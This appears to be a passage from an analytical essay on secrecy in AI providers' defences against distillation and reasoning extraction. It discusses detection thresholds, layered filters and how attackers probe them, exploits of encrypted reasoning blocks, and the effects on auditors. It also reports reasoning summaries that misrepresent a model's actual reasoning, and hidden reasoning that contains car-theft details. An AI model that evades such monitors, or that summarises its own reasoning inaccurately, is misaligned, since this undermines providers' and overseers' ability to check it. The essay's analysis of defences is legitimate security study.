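A secret can be useful even if it eventually gets out. For example, measuring a model's hidden dimension became far more expensive and less exact after OpenAI restricted logit bias, and few people will pay hundreds of thousands of dollars to learn it.

A defence can be valuable even if it only delays copying. Kerckhoffs thought tactical messages mattered for only a few hours, so a field cipher had to resist the enemy for only that long. A model's lead over its competitors lasts longer but is also temporary, so a delay of several months may protect most of the lead's value.

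The delay can also be very short. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Secrecy also helps a provider detect attackers. An attacker who knows the detection threshold can stay below it from the start, but one who doesn't has to guess or experiment, and the experiments leave traces. This is a good reason to keep thresholds secret even when the provider publishes the general method.

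Secrecy can also make layered defences more effective. If a filter and an abuse detector each miss 10% of attacks, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1%. An attacker who knows exactly how both work can look for attacks that both miss, and may succeed much more than 1% of the time. Keeping the details secret slows that search, although it doesn't remove the gaps.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by about 90% to 99%, which the company describes as early evidence. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the result as a fall in "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", so it may not apply to campaigns that collect ordinary answers. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects,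 so if distillers hid their activity better, that would also appear as a reduction. The figure doesn't show how much secrecy contributed, because some of the company's defences, such as the check on reasoning blocks, are public.

### False assurance and the loss to auditors

Secrecy can make a weak system look safe to the people who run it. Panfilov and colleagues report that the cryptographer Matthew Green told providers in May 2026 that customers could reuse encrypted reasoning blocks. By Green's account, the providers did not acknowledge any security implications. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek were exploiting the same weakness in Claude that summer, so encryption was hiding the reasoning from ordinary customers but not from the competitors with the most reason to want it. The providers did not block the attacks that Panfilov and colleagues had demonstrated until they received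 the researchers' report.

When outside auditors follow a provider's rules and attackers don't, the auditors lose more. A distillation detector could also easily flag auditors, because they may send the same questions many times, compare accounts and repeat the test every week to check which model a service is running.

The American agencies also advise companies to "subtly alter responses" to people they suspect of distillation, so that the answers are less useful as training data. This works only if the recipients don't notice, and the agencies report that Chinese companies check the quality of answers for signs of such countermeasures. An auditor can tell when it has been blocked, but one with fewer resources than these companies might not notice altered answers and could publish results about a version of the service that ordinary customers never see. A business flagged by mistake would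 get worse answers.

Even a low false positive rate can block many legitimate requests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts the rate for Anthropic's classifiers at under 0.1%. At just below that rate, almost 1,000 of every million legitimate requests would be wrongly blocked, and Anthropic may charge customers for the blocked requests.

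A compromise that gave auditors and other researchers special access would also give attackers a reason to pose as researchers. Anthropic says that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its accounts for education, security research and startups, and it has tightened verification for all three.

Hiding a model's reasoning also makes oversight harder, because outsiders have to rely on the provider's summary. Panfilov and colleagues found many summaries that misrepresented the reasoning they recovered. In one example, the summary describes Claude Opus 4.8 working through a geometry problem step by step, but in the recovered text the model recognises the problem and states the correct answer before calculating anything.

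Panfilov and colleagues argue that, considering safety alone, showing users the full reasoning would be better because many more people could look for problems. They suggest that providers could eventually do this for older models. One argument they see against it is that a model may need to think about harmful information to decide not to share it.

### Trade secrets and safety

Providers give both competition and safety as reasons for secrecy, but a leak can damage one without affecting the other. Architecture is mainly a trade secret, and little of a model's safety depends on keeping it secret. Knowing that the hidden state has 4,096 numbers may help a competitor guess the model's size, but it doesn't let anyone bypass a refusal. Architecture is also the hardest item in the comparison to change, because the provider would have to train a new model.

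The important exception is a product built on an open-weight model, which attackers can download and study once they have identified it. The operator can reduce this risk by adding protections outside the model, which the download doesn't include.

A watermark pattern has little commercial value to a competitor, but someone who steals it can falsely attribute text to the model or hide the origin of the model's real output. A filter's boundary has some value as intellectual property, but the main danger of exposing it is that people can use it to get harmful requests through.

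Hidden reasoning falls into both groups. It is commercially valuable because it makes better training data than answers alone. It can also contain material that a filter on the final answer would miss. In one test by Panfilov and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning included details about how thieves steal cars, while its answer contained only advice for manufacturers.

Anthropic argues that copying is a safety problem as well as a commercial loss, because the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. The copying company could build its own safeguards, but Anthropic says that companies have released such models without adequate protection. If so, the danger comes from the new model, and keeping Claude's architecture or system prompt secret would not reduce it.

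Strong safeguards on the original model can help prevent copying. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable but gave up because Fable's safeguards made the results worse. Its employees had tested Fable's safeguards and compared them with other models', but this didn't help them get past Fable's. They switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they judged less well protected.
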